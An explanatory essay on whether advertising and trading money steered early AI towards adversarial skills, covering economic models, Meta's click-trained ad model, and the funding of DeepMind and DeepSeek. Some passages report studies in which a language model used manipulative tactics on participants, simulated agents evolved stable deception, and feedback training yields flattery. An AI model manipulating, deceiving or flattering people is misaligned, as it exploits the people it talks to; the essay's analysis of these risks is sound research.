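# Does early funding of AI in zero-sum competitive markets select for adversarial capabilities?

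## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that makes predictions, sorts things, writes text or takes actions, and most of it today learns to do so from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People pay for it for different reasons. A drug company may want a new molecule, while an advertiser wants a sale that would otherwise go to a competitor. Trading firms pay to trade at a price before their rivals do, and shops pay for software that tracks competitors' prices. Some people worry that money spent on beating competitors has pushed AI towards persuading people, exploiting weaknesses and predicting opponents, early enough for those skills to develop before others.

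The worry predates today's chatbots. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, an insider from the chatbot company Cognea recalled that its fairly simple programs could double sales whenever the company wanted a user to buy more. The insider also warned about the commercial forces steering the technology. The sales claim is a recollection without a comparison group, so it is better evidence of what sellers wanted than of what the programs could do.

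Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued that AI might become highly persuasive before it can plan over months. Digital advertising, worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, is a plausible source of demand for persuasive AI. Persuasion also suits AI training, because each attempt takes minutes and its result is quick to measure. Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour to talk to a system and then report their opinions. The same amount of practice at planning over months would cost far more. Barnes was not very confident that persuasion would come first. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before long-range strategic planning, and 30% each for a persuasive companion and a persuasive assistant, and called the numbers "very made-up".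 Her reasons for doubt included that humans probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers, and that political canvassing seems to change few minds.

### The claim in five steps

Spelled out, the claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. Some markets pay for AI mainly because it gives the buyer an advantage over someone else.
2. Those markets pay early, before customers with other needs spend on a comparable scale.
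3. Developers train systems on those markets' own measures of success, such as clicks or trading profit.
4. The skills that result mature before other skills do.
5. Those skills persist, or carry over into AI built for other purposes.

Any of these can fail while the rest hold. An advertising company could spend early and heavily on general research but train little of what it builds on clicks. A system trained on clicks might learn only to write shorter sentences. AI might become persuasive early because persuasion is easy to practise, which would be true even without advertisers. Barnes herself notes that training on ordinary customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, whoever funds them.

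The word "select" comes from biology. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve, so that some characteristics thrive and others disappear. In AI, these forces act during training and when developers, consumers and regulators decide which systems to use, copy or ban. The paper distinguishes selection from competition, since even intense competition may change nothing in a system that cannot adapt. Establishing the claim therefore requires evidence that the AI in a market changed in response to competition, not just that the market was fiercely competitive.

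### Zero-sum and relative-advantage markets

A market, or part of one, is zero-sum when one party's gain equals the losses of others. Suppose news lifts the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.02, and a slow seller has not yet withdrawn an offer at $10.00. A fast trader who buys 1,000 shares gains $20, and the seller loses $20. Traders call this latency arbitrage. The fast trader also has to pay for fast equipment, so the two together are worse off than before.

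Few markets are purely zero-sum. In a relative-advantage market, buyers pay mainly to do better than rivals or counterparties, even if some new value is also created. For example, an advertisement might bring a café 100 extra customers, of whom 80 used to go to the café next door and 20 used to stay at home. At most 20 of those visits add anything to the total.

| Use of AI | Where the buyer's gain comes from | Place on the scale |
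|---|---|---|
| Racing to trade on an outdated price | Almost entirely from the slower trader | Near zero-sum |
| Setting prices against rivals | Partly from rivals and customers, partly from matching supply to demand | Mixed |
| Advertising | Partly from rivals, partly from people who discover something they want | Mixed |
| Writing software | Mostly from work that the program now does | Mostly new value |
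| Discovering drugs | Mostly from patients who get better, though firms also race for patents | Mostly new value |

The placings are rough, and a business can move along the scale. O'Reilly's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* gives the example of Amazon, whose product search saved shoppers time and money and gave sellers a far larger market. Then growth slowed, the company needed wider profit margins, and its advertising business began to work against the shoppers the search had served. Anyone who sorts markets into good and bad is also liable to commit the "fixed-pie error" that Hammond and colleagues mention, the human habit of taking an interaction for zero-sum when it is not.

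### How a market's money reaches a machine

A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction or a paragraph. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. A large language model is a model that has learned from huge amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. Its first round of training, pre-training, gives it a broad base of knowledge, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular job. One way to fine-tune is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score called a reward, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The choice of reward matters because the model learns whatever raises it.

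Meta, the owner of Facebook, provides a real case. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the company trained a language model, AdLlama, to rewrite advertisements. They began with old campaigns in which an advertiser had changed only the wording, and from each pair of texts they marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as the better. A separate "reward model" learned from these pairs to score any new text. AdLlama then wrote advertisements, the reward model scored them, and training pushed AdLlama towards the maximum of

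*score − β × drift − α × length*

where *drift* measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from that of a reference model, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the advertisement is true or whether the person who clicked was glad of it. The drift penalty is at best an indirect brake, since it holds the model near a more conventional way of writing. A reward of this type, which scores the result and ignores how the model reached it, is an outcome-only reward.

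AdLlama is an ad-writing model trained on clicks, the market's own measure. In a ten-week trial in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had it got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Clicks alone don't show whether the new wording was clearer or just pushier, and the advertisers could still edit or reject every suggestion. Researchers were already using predicted clicks as a reward in 2019, according to *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey of the field.

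This is the training effect, in which a system trains on a market's own measure of success and learns whatever raises it. In the financing effect, profits from a market pay for AI research that need not serve that market. Meta illustrates both. AdLlama was built from Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, and Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising. Advertising could have paid for Llama 2 even if the model was never trained on clicks.

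The two effects need different evidence. Company accounts and some judgement about who else would have paid can establish a financing effect. Establishing a training effect requires knowing what the reward was and comparing the system's behaviour before and after training. Even if the financing effect were enormous, the claim would be weak without a training effect, because the early, plentiful funding would not have favoured any adversarial skill.

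Even a strong training effect may not spread beyond the model that was trained. Fine-tuning AdLlama did not change the weights of Llama 2, and AdLlama's learned behavior would reach other systems only if someone reused its weights, data or method. Transfer, the use of a skill or behavior learned on one task in a different task, therefore needs separate evidence.

### The skills in question

An adversarial capability is an ability to gain at the expense of another party who would resist if they understood what was happening. Four terms recur in discussions of it, and not all of them name something adversarial in itself.

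Persuasion, the broadest term, means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, as when a friend talks you into seeing a film by describing the plot. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them true and relevant reasons. A hotel manipulates visitors to its website if it announces "only one room left" when there are thirty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a part of persuasion, and deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. It sets coercion apart because coercion forcibly removes a person's options and does not work on their reasoning.

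The border is hard to draw in practice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that someone can build a misleading case by selecting among true facts, and that there may be no clear line between doing this and rational persuasion. Most advertising falls in this gray area. For example, a car advertisement can list the car's real virtues and omit its repair record without stating anything false.

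Exploitation means profiting from another party's weakness or mistake, as when a mechanic sells a needless repair to a driver who clearly knows nothing about engines. Opponent modelling means predicting what another agent knows, wants or will do, to choose a better action against it. A buyer at a flea market does this when they see the stallholder start to pack up and guess that a low offer will now succeed.

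That guess about the stallholder could also help two people reach a bargain that suits them both. Hammond and colleagues list modelling other agents among the remedies for AI systems that share a goal but fail to coordinate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) raises the possibility that research on cooperation unavoidably increases skill at coercion too. The hope is that coercive gains on different sides will largely cancel through deterrence while cooperative gains add up, but this is a hypothesis, and it assumes that the gains are widely spread. If cooperative and coercive skills do develop together, money spent on beating opponents also buys some ability to work with them, and "adversarial" describes how the skills are used more than the skills themselves.

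### Being able to and being inclined to

A system can have an ability that it seldom uses. Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, measured ability and use separately in nine studies of the language model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, or read information cards that favored one side. In one version of the conversation, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

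In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. The lower figure is more relevant to markets because a respectable company would put its sales assistant in roughly the same position, with a goal to sell but no instructions to do so unfairly. That figure does not apply to ordinary conversation, where the model has no side to argue.

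More manipulation did not reliably bring more success, either. On public policy, one version of the model used the tactics more than three times as often as the other, but both moved opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that participants already leaned towards. If the policy result held in real markets, rewarding changed minds would not always favour manipulation.

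Competition can still shape inclinations as well as abilities. Hammond and colleagues argue that deceptive or aggressive tendencies could emerge where systems are chosen for their performance relative to others, since one agent's loss then becomes another's gain. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simulated bidding contest, where language-model agents revised their strategies over repeated rounds and deceptive strategies appeared, intensified and became stable. The simulation supports the mechanism, but historical evidence is needed to show whether real buyers have triggered it in real products.

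### Buyers of AI and developers of AI

The claim examined here concerns competition among the customers who buy AI systems, and what that competition rewards in the systems they buy. The term "AI race" usually refers to competition among developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The fear there is that developers will gradually cut safety precautions to get ahead, which Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom. That could happen even if every customer were a hospital rather than a competitor in a zero-sum market.

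Sometimes the developer is also in the customer's position. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes AI companies preparing to sell advertising, and traces a race for data on people's online behaviour to OpenAI's search service in late 2024 and its web browser in October 2025. A company that sells advertising inside its own chatbot competes with other developers for users and also has an interest in what those users buy.

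## Why might markets overpay for an advantage over rivals?

Suppose a software company can build one of two AI tools, each at a cost of $4 million. The first moves $10 million of profit from a rival to its buyer. The second creates $8 million of new value, but its buyer keeps only $3 million because the rest goes to customers through lower prices and to other firms that copy the idea. A buyer would pay up to $10 million for the first tool and at most $3 million for the second, so the company builds the first. This leaves everyone as a group $4 million poorer, because the $10 million only changed hands and $4 million was spent building the tool. The second tool would have left them $4 million richer, but it would sell for less than it costs to build.

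An investment's private return is what it earns its owner, and its social return is what it adds for everyone taken together. Before costs, the first tool has a private return of $10 million and a social return of zero. The second has a private return of $3 million and a social return of $8 million.

The seller of the first tool may also be able to sell it to the rival, which would pay up to $10 million to avoid losing its profit. If both firms buy it and the effects cancel out, each is back where it started, minus the price of the tool. These numbers are invented. Whether real markets resemble this example depends on how much of a buyer's gain comes at someone else's expense, and on how much of a useful invention's value the buyer can keep.

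### Knowing something a little earlier

Early information is the classic case of a gap between the two returns. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will soon learn anyway, such as next season's weather. Discovery is finding something that would stay hidden unless someone looked, such as the properties of a new metal.

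In his example of foreknowledge, many identical farmers each have 100 sacks of corn now. Next year each will harvest 200 sacks if the weather is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims on the harvest. A good-weather claim pays one sack next year if the weather is good, and a bad-weather claim pays one sack if it is bad. Otherwise the claims pay nothing. A good-weather claim costs 0.3 sacks of today's corn and a bad-weather claim costs 0.5, because corn is worth more when it is scarce.

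One farmer learns that the weather will be good, which makes that farmer's 80 bad-weather claims worthless. Nobody else knows this, so the farmer can still sell them for 40 sacks and use those sacks to buy 133 good-weather claims. Next year the farmer has 333 sacks instead of 200, and the neighbours have 133 fewer between them.

Now suppose every farmer hears the news at once. Nobody will buy a bad-weather claim, the price of a good-weather claim rises to 0.5, and everyone ends up with the same 200 sacks they would have had anyway. The news is worth a lot to a farmer who alone has it but nothing to the farmers as a group, so whatever the first farmer spent to get it early is a loss to the group.

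This result depends on the farmers being unable to change what they grow. Hirshleifer also considered the case where each farmer can give up one sack now to get 2.5 more next year, but must choose whether the extra comes in good weather or bad. At the original prices all of them prepare for bad weather, since 2.5 bad-weather claims are worth 1.25 sacks and 2.5 good-weather claims only 0.75. Even the farmer who knows that good weather is coming does this, and sells the resulting claims to neighbours who don't know. Once the news is public, prices change and everyone prepares for the weather that will actually come. Early information can be useful to everyone if it gets out in time to change what people do. The informed farmer has a reason to spread it, because anyone who bought good-weather claims at 0.3 profits when the price rises to 0.5.

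A program that predicts a share price a few milliseconds before it moves provides almost pure foreknowledge, since nobody can plant a field or cancel a factory in that time. A program that finds a new drug makes a discovery, but discoveries also bring chances to profit from foreknowledge. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce his patent, with little success. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could instead have bet on the price of cotton or of land that would grow it, since he was the first to know what was coming. Such profits have no fixed relation to an invention's usefulness, so Hirshleifer concluded that inventors' total rewards might be too large or too small.

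### Competing for a fixed prize

In the corn example only one farmer could get the news early. When several firms can pay for an advantage, they spend against each other, and economists describe this with a model called a rent-seeking contest. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *x_i* the amount that firm *i* spends, and *Σx* the amount that all the firms spend together. If a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, its expected payoff is

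*V · x_i / Σx − x_i*

Each firm raises its spending until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V(Σx − x_i)/(Σx)² = 1*. With *n* identical firms, each spends *(n − 1)V/n²*, for a total of *(n − 1)V/n*.

Two firms competing for a prize of $100 million spend $25 million each, or $50 million in all. Five firms spend $16 million each, or $80 million in all, and each can expect a profit of $4 million. All five would be better off if they agreed to spend almost nothing and leave the winner to chance, but then any one of them could gain by breaking the agreement.

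Cheaper technology doesn't reduce the waste. If AI halves the cost of a given amount of effort, the firms buy twice as much effort and spend the same amount, because only their shares of the total effort matter. In this contest, a firm that spends slightly less than its rival has only slightly worse odds. If the biggest spender always won, the standard theory predicts that identical firms would together spend the entire value of the prize on average.

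Better technology could draw firms further into such contests. Glode and Ordoñez (2022), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, model firms that divide their resources between creating value and capturing value that would otherwise go to others. In their model, progress such as better data processing shifts resources disproportionately towards capturing value, even when it improves value creation by far more. The contest suggests one way this could happen, since firms also compete to capture newly created value. If the prize grows from $100 million to $200 million, two firms will together spend $100 million on winning it, instead of $50 million. Glode and Ordoñez apply their model to the rise of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell in fractions of a second. Their result is theoretical, however, and doesn't measure how far real firms have shifted.

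An obvious reply is that the profit available in a market limits what firms will spend to win it. In the contest, total spending stays below *V* however many firms take part. Similarly, equipment sales to speed traders are limited by what the traders can earn from their races, which researchers have estimated from trading records. Hirshleifer adds two practical limits on speculation: people can bet only as much as they have, and many future events have no betting market.

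The reply is sound as long as firms judge their chances correctly. In Hirshleifer's example of misjudgment, a horse race costs $100 to run and gives breeders information worth $5. An owner who is sure of having the fastest horse expects to win $90 from betting, too little to pay for the race. Two such owners, each sure of a different horse, together expect to win $180, so they will gladly share the cost. Investors who each back a different trading system could overspend in the same way.

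### Paying people to find things out

Another reply is that some of the profit from knowing more than others pays for a useful service, which is making prices more accurate. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit by investigating a company. Nobody would then investigate, and prices would stop reflecting that information. Prices can therefore stay informative only if they are wrong often enough to reward the people who correct them.

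Accurate prices matter outside the stock market because people use them to make decisions. Suppose an analyst works out that a mine is nearly empty and sells its shares. The price falls, and a railway company that was about to build a line to the mine reconsiders. The analyst's profit came from whoever bought the shares, but the railway company has saved money. This defence works less well for a trader who reacts to a public announcement a thousandth of a second before everyone else, because the railway company would have heard the news in time anyway.

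Even for slower research, theory doesn't establish that traders spend too much. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, study traders who first pay for information and then submit orders that depend on the price. Trading on good information makes the price more informative for everyone. Traders ignore this benefit, which pushes them toward trading too little on private information. But the information also contains errors, which move the price and put assets in the wrong hands. Traders ignore this harm too, which pushes them toward trading too much. Either effect can be larger, and traders may buy too much information or too little.

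### Taking customers from rivals

Firms can also beat their rivals by offering something better. Economists call the profit that an innovating firm takes from its rivals business stealing. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 how it can draw too many firms into a market. Someone who opens a third bakery on a street counts every loaf sold as a gain, even though the other two bakeries would have sold most of those loaves without the expense of a third oven. But customers may value the new bakery's bread at more than they pay for it, and the owner has no reason to count that benefit either. Whether the street ends up with too many bakeries or too few depends on whether the business stealing or the uncounted benefit to customers is larger.

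Zhang and Zhang (2026) estimated both for companies that develop AI models in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. They have since revised the January paper and retitled it *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to language models. A typical leading model there loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers take about four-fifths of what it loses.

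That might look like a recipe for overinvestment, but Zhang and Zhang reach the opposite conclusion. In their main calculation,

*business stealing / benefit the developer doesn't capture = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)*

Here *s* is one developer's share of the market, and *s₀* is the share held by outside alternatives such as free models, from which the developer can take customers without taking profit from a rival. With *s* = 0.27 and *s₀* = 0.19, the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. This means that for each dollar of benefit customers get from an improved model without paying for it, the developer takes 74 cents of profit from rivals. Because the unpaid benefit is larger than the profit taken from rivals, developers invest too little. Other assumptions about profit margins and customers' sensitivity to price give ratios between 0.15 and 0.89.

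The main assumption behind these figures is logit, a standard description of demand in which an improved AI model draws customers from all the others in proportion to their existing shares. The calculation also assumes three leading developers of equal size whose rivals don't change their investment plans in response. In the formula above, the ratio can never exceed one, because the numerator is the denominator minus *s₀*. The formula therefore guarantees the conclusion that developers underinvest, and the data determine only how far below one the ratio falls. The other estimates are better evidence for that conclusion because they could have exceeded one but didn't.

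The calculation also counts the profits of the developers' customers as a benefit to society. If a trading firm uses a better model to take money from another trading firm, the calculation counts the first firm's gain but not the second firm's loss. The estimate is therefore some evidence that competition among AI developers isn't wasteful in itself, but it can't show whether their customers overpay for an advantage over one another.

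### How money steers research

If some customers do overpay, the next question is whether researchers follow the money. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, models an economy with two kinds of technology, such as clean and dirty energy, and a fixed number of scientists who choose which to work on. They move towards the better-paid field until both pay the same:

*η₁ · N₁^δ · π₁ = η₂ · N₂^δ · π₂*

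For each field, *η* measures how easy research is, *N* how far the technology has advanced, and *π* how much profit a new invention brings. The exponent *δ* sets how much past advances help with the next one.

A larger market usually raises *π* and attracts scientists. Acemoglu cites his earlier study with Joshua Linn, in which a 1% larger market for a type of drug was associated with a 4% increase in new non-generic drugs. The effect can reverse if the two technologies are poor substitutes, because the neglected technology then becomes scarce and expensive enough to draw scientists back. A higher markup, the margin between price and production cost, also generally raises *π*.

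Unless someone has to pay for the harm, a scientist earns the same from an engine whether or not its exhaust makes the neighbours ill. As a result, the market directs too much research to harmful technologies.

Past advances in a field affect new research there through the term *N^δ*. A head start makes a field easier to work in, which attracts more scientists and extends the lead. But the advanced technology's products become cheaper as they become plentiful, so inventing more of them pays less. Which effect is stronger depends on *δ* and on *σ*, which measures how easily one technology's output can replace the other's. If *δ* is below 1/*σ*, falling prices eventually draw scientists back to the neglected field, but above that level all research ends up in one field. If head starts compound in AI, early spending on adversarial skills would have a much longer effect. In the version of the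 model that runs over time, each field also builds partly on the other's advances.

Acemoglu derives how far the market's mix of technologies differs from the best one. When markups are equal and only the second technology does unpriced harm, the result simplifies to

*best ratio / market ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ / (1 − δσ))*

Both ratios compare the level of the second technology with that of the first, and *τ* is the harm from an advance as a fraction of what it adds to output. If *τ* = 0.2 and *σ* = 2, the best ratio is 64% of the market's when past advances give no help (*δ* = 0) and 41% when *δ* = 0.25. The same harm therefore distorts research more when past advances help.

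The results on market size, markups and past advances apply to any buyer. If advertisers are numerous and pay high margins, then in the model research moves towards what they want, whether or not their gains come at rivals' expense. Acemoglu's estimates cover industrial automation, health care and energy, but no zero-sum use of AI. He comes closest in a footnote on technologies that harm others, which includes "defensive innovations" that established firms make to stop rivals from gaining market share.

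Treating a rival's lost profit as the harm *τ* therefore extends the model. With this extension, a purely zero-sum tool has *τ* = 1, since the rival's loss cancels the whole gain, and the best amount of research on it is zero. Most real uses of AI would fall between 0 and 1, and subsidies or regulation could in principle shift scientists towards better ones.

The model also assumes a fixed number of scientists, so every researcher who works on advertising is one fewer for medicine. If advertising profits pay for researchers whom nobody would otherwise have hired (the financing effect), the number of scientists grows and medicine may lose nothing.

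### Paying too much and paying first

Even if companies in zero-sum markets overpay for AI, they might not be early buyers. Shops could spend far too much on software for undercutting each other twenty years after hospitals had bought all the AI they needed. And the first customers for a technology may put it to excellent use.

Rivalry gives firms a reason to hurry, because foreknowledge is worthless once everyone has it, but the hurry isn't always excessive. Zhang and Zhang also simulated two AI developers who decide each month whether to release a new model. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four times a year. A cartel that maximised their joint profit would have each release three times, so competition speeds up releases. Yet the best number for developers and customers together would be twelve, or six under a different estimate of customers'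 sensitivity to price.

Four other reasons could explain why advertising and trading would buy AI early: these markets have plenty of data, get fast feedback, can apply a small edge across an enormous volume, and can tolerate errors. The table roughly compares advertising and trading with three uses that mostly create new value.

| Use of AI | Data | Wait for a result | Value of a small improvement | Cost of one error |
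|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing online advertisements | Plentiful | Seconds to days | High | Tiny |
| Fast trading | Plentiful | Under a second to minutes | High | Small if each bet is small |
| Ranking web search results | Plentiful | Seconds | High | Small |
| Writing software | Plentiful | Seconds, if there are automatic tests | Moderate | Small to very large |
| Discovering drugs | Scarce | Years | Low until a drug works | Very large |

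A small advantage is worth more when a firm can use it many times and tolerate individual errors. Suppose a trading program is right 51% of the time and places 10,000 independent bets, each of which wins or loses $100. It makes $20,000 on average and has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. A program that diagnosed a disease with 51% accuracy would be useless. In advertising, a gain of a hundredth of a cent per advertisement is worth $10 million over 100 billion advertisements. The trading example overstates the program's chances, however, because real bets often lose at the same time, and a trading firm that makes the same mistake thousands of times in a minute may not survive.

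Web search has all four advantages too, although a good search result mainly helps the person searching. Software has at least two of them. Barnes's argument that persuasion is quick to practise also applies to code that a computer can test in seconds. Digital tasks that people repeat many times therefore tend to have these advantages, whether or not the tasks make anyone worse off. The advantages may explain why advertisers and traders were good early customers for AI, but they don't show that zero-sum competition was the reason.

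Two other reasons bear more directly on the claim. A crude tool for beating rivals can make money from the first day if it is better than what the rivals have, whereas a drug has to work. The tool's buyer can also keep most of the gain, like the buyer of the $10 million tool, without waiting for a patent or losing most of the benefit to customers.

Tools for gaining an advantage over rivals are also a riskier purchase, because others adapt to them. Other traders copy a profitable strategy until it stops being profitable, and people learn to ignore a style of advertisement they have seen too often. By contrast, a search engine's better answer to a question about train times stays useful even if a competitor gives the same answer.

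## How much of the money behind AI came from advertising and trading?

Advertising paid for a large part of corporate AI research in the 2010s, mostly through Google and Facebook. Trading paid for far less, although it funded the launch of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories. By late 2026, subscribers, business customers and investors were also providing enormous sums. Of the two best-known independent laboratories, OpenAI earned a few per cent of its revenue from advertisements and Anthropic earned none.

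Nobody can give a precise total. Companies report their advertising revenue and what they spend on buildings and equipment, but they rarely say how much they spend on AI research, and advertising profit can't be traced once it is mixed with other money. Advertising revenue also overstates the money that came from zero-sum competition, because some advertisements help people find things they want.

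### Google and Facebook in the 2010s

In 2014 Google earned about 90% of its $66 billion revenue from advertising. That January it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that hoped to build general-purpose AI, for a reported £400 million (about $650 million), less than four days of its revenue. DeepMind had almost no customers outside Alphabet, the group that Google became part of in 2015. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that it was owed by the laboratory. Without a rich parent company, DeepMind would have had to find customers or new investors long before then.

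Facebook opened an AI laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University. Advertising brought in 89% of Facebook's revenue that year and 98% by 2017.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by eight researchers, most of them at Google, is probably the most influential paper from this period. It introduced the transformer, a model design that calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to the others. The researchers tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French, and nearly all of today's large language models use a version of it. In 2017, advertising made up about 86% of revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the paper's largest model trained for only three and a half days on eight graphics chips, which a well-equipped university could have afforded. Advertising money probably mattered more for the researchers' salaries and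 freedom to experiment than for computing.

Public money funded this line of research before advertising profits did. Researchers at the University of Montreal published the attention mechanism, the transformer's central idea, in 2014. In 2012 a University of Toronto team supported by Canadian research grants built AlexNet, an image-recognition system that made far fewer errors than its rivals and set off the boom in neural networks. It ran on two graphics cards designed for video games. Google bought the team's three-person company the next year. Advertising profits therefore expanded research that publicly funded work had already shown to be promising, and gamers had paid for much of the hardware development.

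Money from companies outside advertising and trading also mattered. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft, whose main business is software and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). OpenAI's GPT-3 model followed in 2020 and convinced many people that making models larger would keep improving them.

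### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

One of those people was Liang Wenfeng, a Chinese hedge fund manager. Liang and two former classmates began trading shares in 2008 and in 2015 set up High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. According to Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek*, High-Flyer tried machine learning in 2016, built it into its products in 2018 and managed more than $12 billion at its peak.

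High-Flyer's stock of graphics chips grew from 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that in 2021 the firm put 1 billion yuan, about $155 million, into a supercomputer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Even two years later, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) quotes one of Liang's business partners, who recalled that people didn't take Liang seriously when he talked about training his own models on 10,000 chips.

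Liang told Yu that "just a few cards would be enough" for investment alone, and that he bought the rest of the machine's cards mainly out of curiosity. This is the founder's own account, and High-Flyer did use AI to trade, so the machine may have helped the trading business more than he suggested.

In December 2021 High-Flyer apologised to its investors for record losses at some of its funds and admitted that its AI had mistimed trades. Its assets eventually shrank by more than a third. It still had enough money to launch DeepSeek in May 2023, pay for it from its own research budget and lend it staff. Liang said at the time that the new company's models were "not directly related to quants or finance". He had talked to venture capital firms but found that many wanted a commercial product too soon.

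High-Flyer later recovered, and its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025. Aigazine estimated the firm's yearly revenue at more than $700 million, assuming standard hedge fund fees, so the figure is only a rough guide to what Liang could spend on DeepSeek.

DeepSeek didn't raise money from outside until June 2026. It then took in about 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A second round in October brought in 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion. The technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest investors, and state-owned investors provided 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round (智东西, 2026, *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*). Trading profits were essential to DeepSeek for its first three years but a minor source of its funds after that. Even if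 all of Liang's 20 billion yuan came from trading, it made up only about 13% of the two rounds.

Other Chinese quantitative funds have also moved into AI, though DeepSeek is by far the largest result. Caixin's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) describes three of them. Ubiquant trains its own language models, and its researchers helped reproduce the method behind DeepSeek's R1 model. Renaissance Era works with research institutions on biomedicine, and Baiont develops AI to help local businesses with production and research. Baiont's founder, Feng Ji, has since begun building an operating system for AI agents, according to Hedgeweek's *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents*. Caixin also reports that these funds filled a gap left by Chinese venture capital firms, which preferred simpler businesses to risky AI research. If so, at least some of this work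 would not have happened as early without trading money.

American trading money reached AI through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister trading firm, which supplied about $500 million of Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022. A jury later convicted FTX's founder of stealing customers' deposits, so much of that money may not have been trading profit.

### The position in late 2026

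Meta, Facebook's parent company, still gets almost all its revenue from advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of the $64.60 billion (98%) it reported for the third quarter (Meta, 2026). The company made $34.91 billion of capital investments, more than half its revenue, mostly in data centres and the machines in them. It also released Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Meta's first frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. Advertising appears to be a large source of funding for Meta's AI, though the same machines also run its advertising and social networks.

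Alphabet is less dependent on advertising than it was. Its third-quarter revenue was $127.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion, and Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI models, brought in $30.71 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Advertising on YouTube and partner websites together brought in about $17.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025, based on figures in investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025).

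The partner websites' revenue has hardly changed since then. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that they showed 14% fewer advertisements at a 14% higher price. If YouTube's advertising grew as fast as search did, advertising made up about 64% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 72% a year earlier.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Share from advertising | Main other sources |
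|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $64.6 billion | 98% | Very small |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $127.6 billion | About 64% (estimate) | Cloud computing, subscriptions |
| OpenAI | Yearly pace in late 2026 | About $50 billion | 4% to 6% | Subscriptions, business customers |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | None | Metered use, subscriptions |

Advertising profits no longer cover everything Alphabet builds, so lenders and shareholders now pay for part of the expansion. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, while its businesses generated $42.3 billion in cash. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, notes that the company sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares. Most of Alphabet's profit still comes from the division that contains Search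 and YouTube, which earned $39.2 billion before interest and tax, against $11.1 billion for the cloud division.

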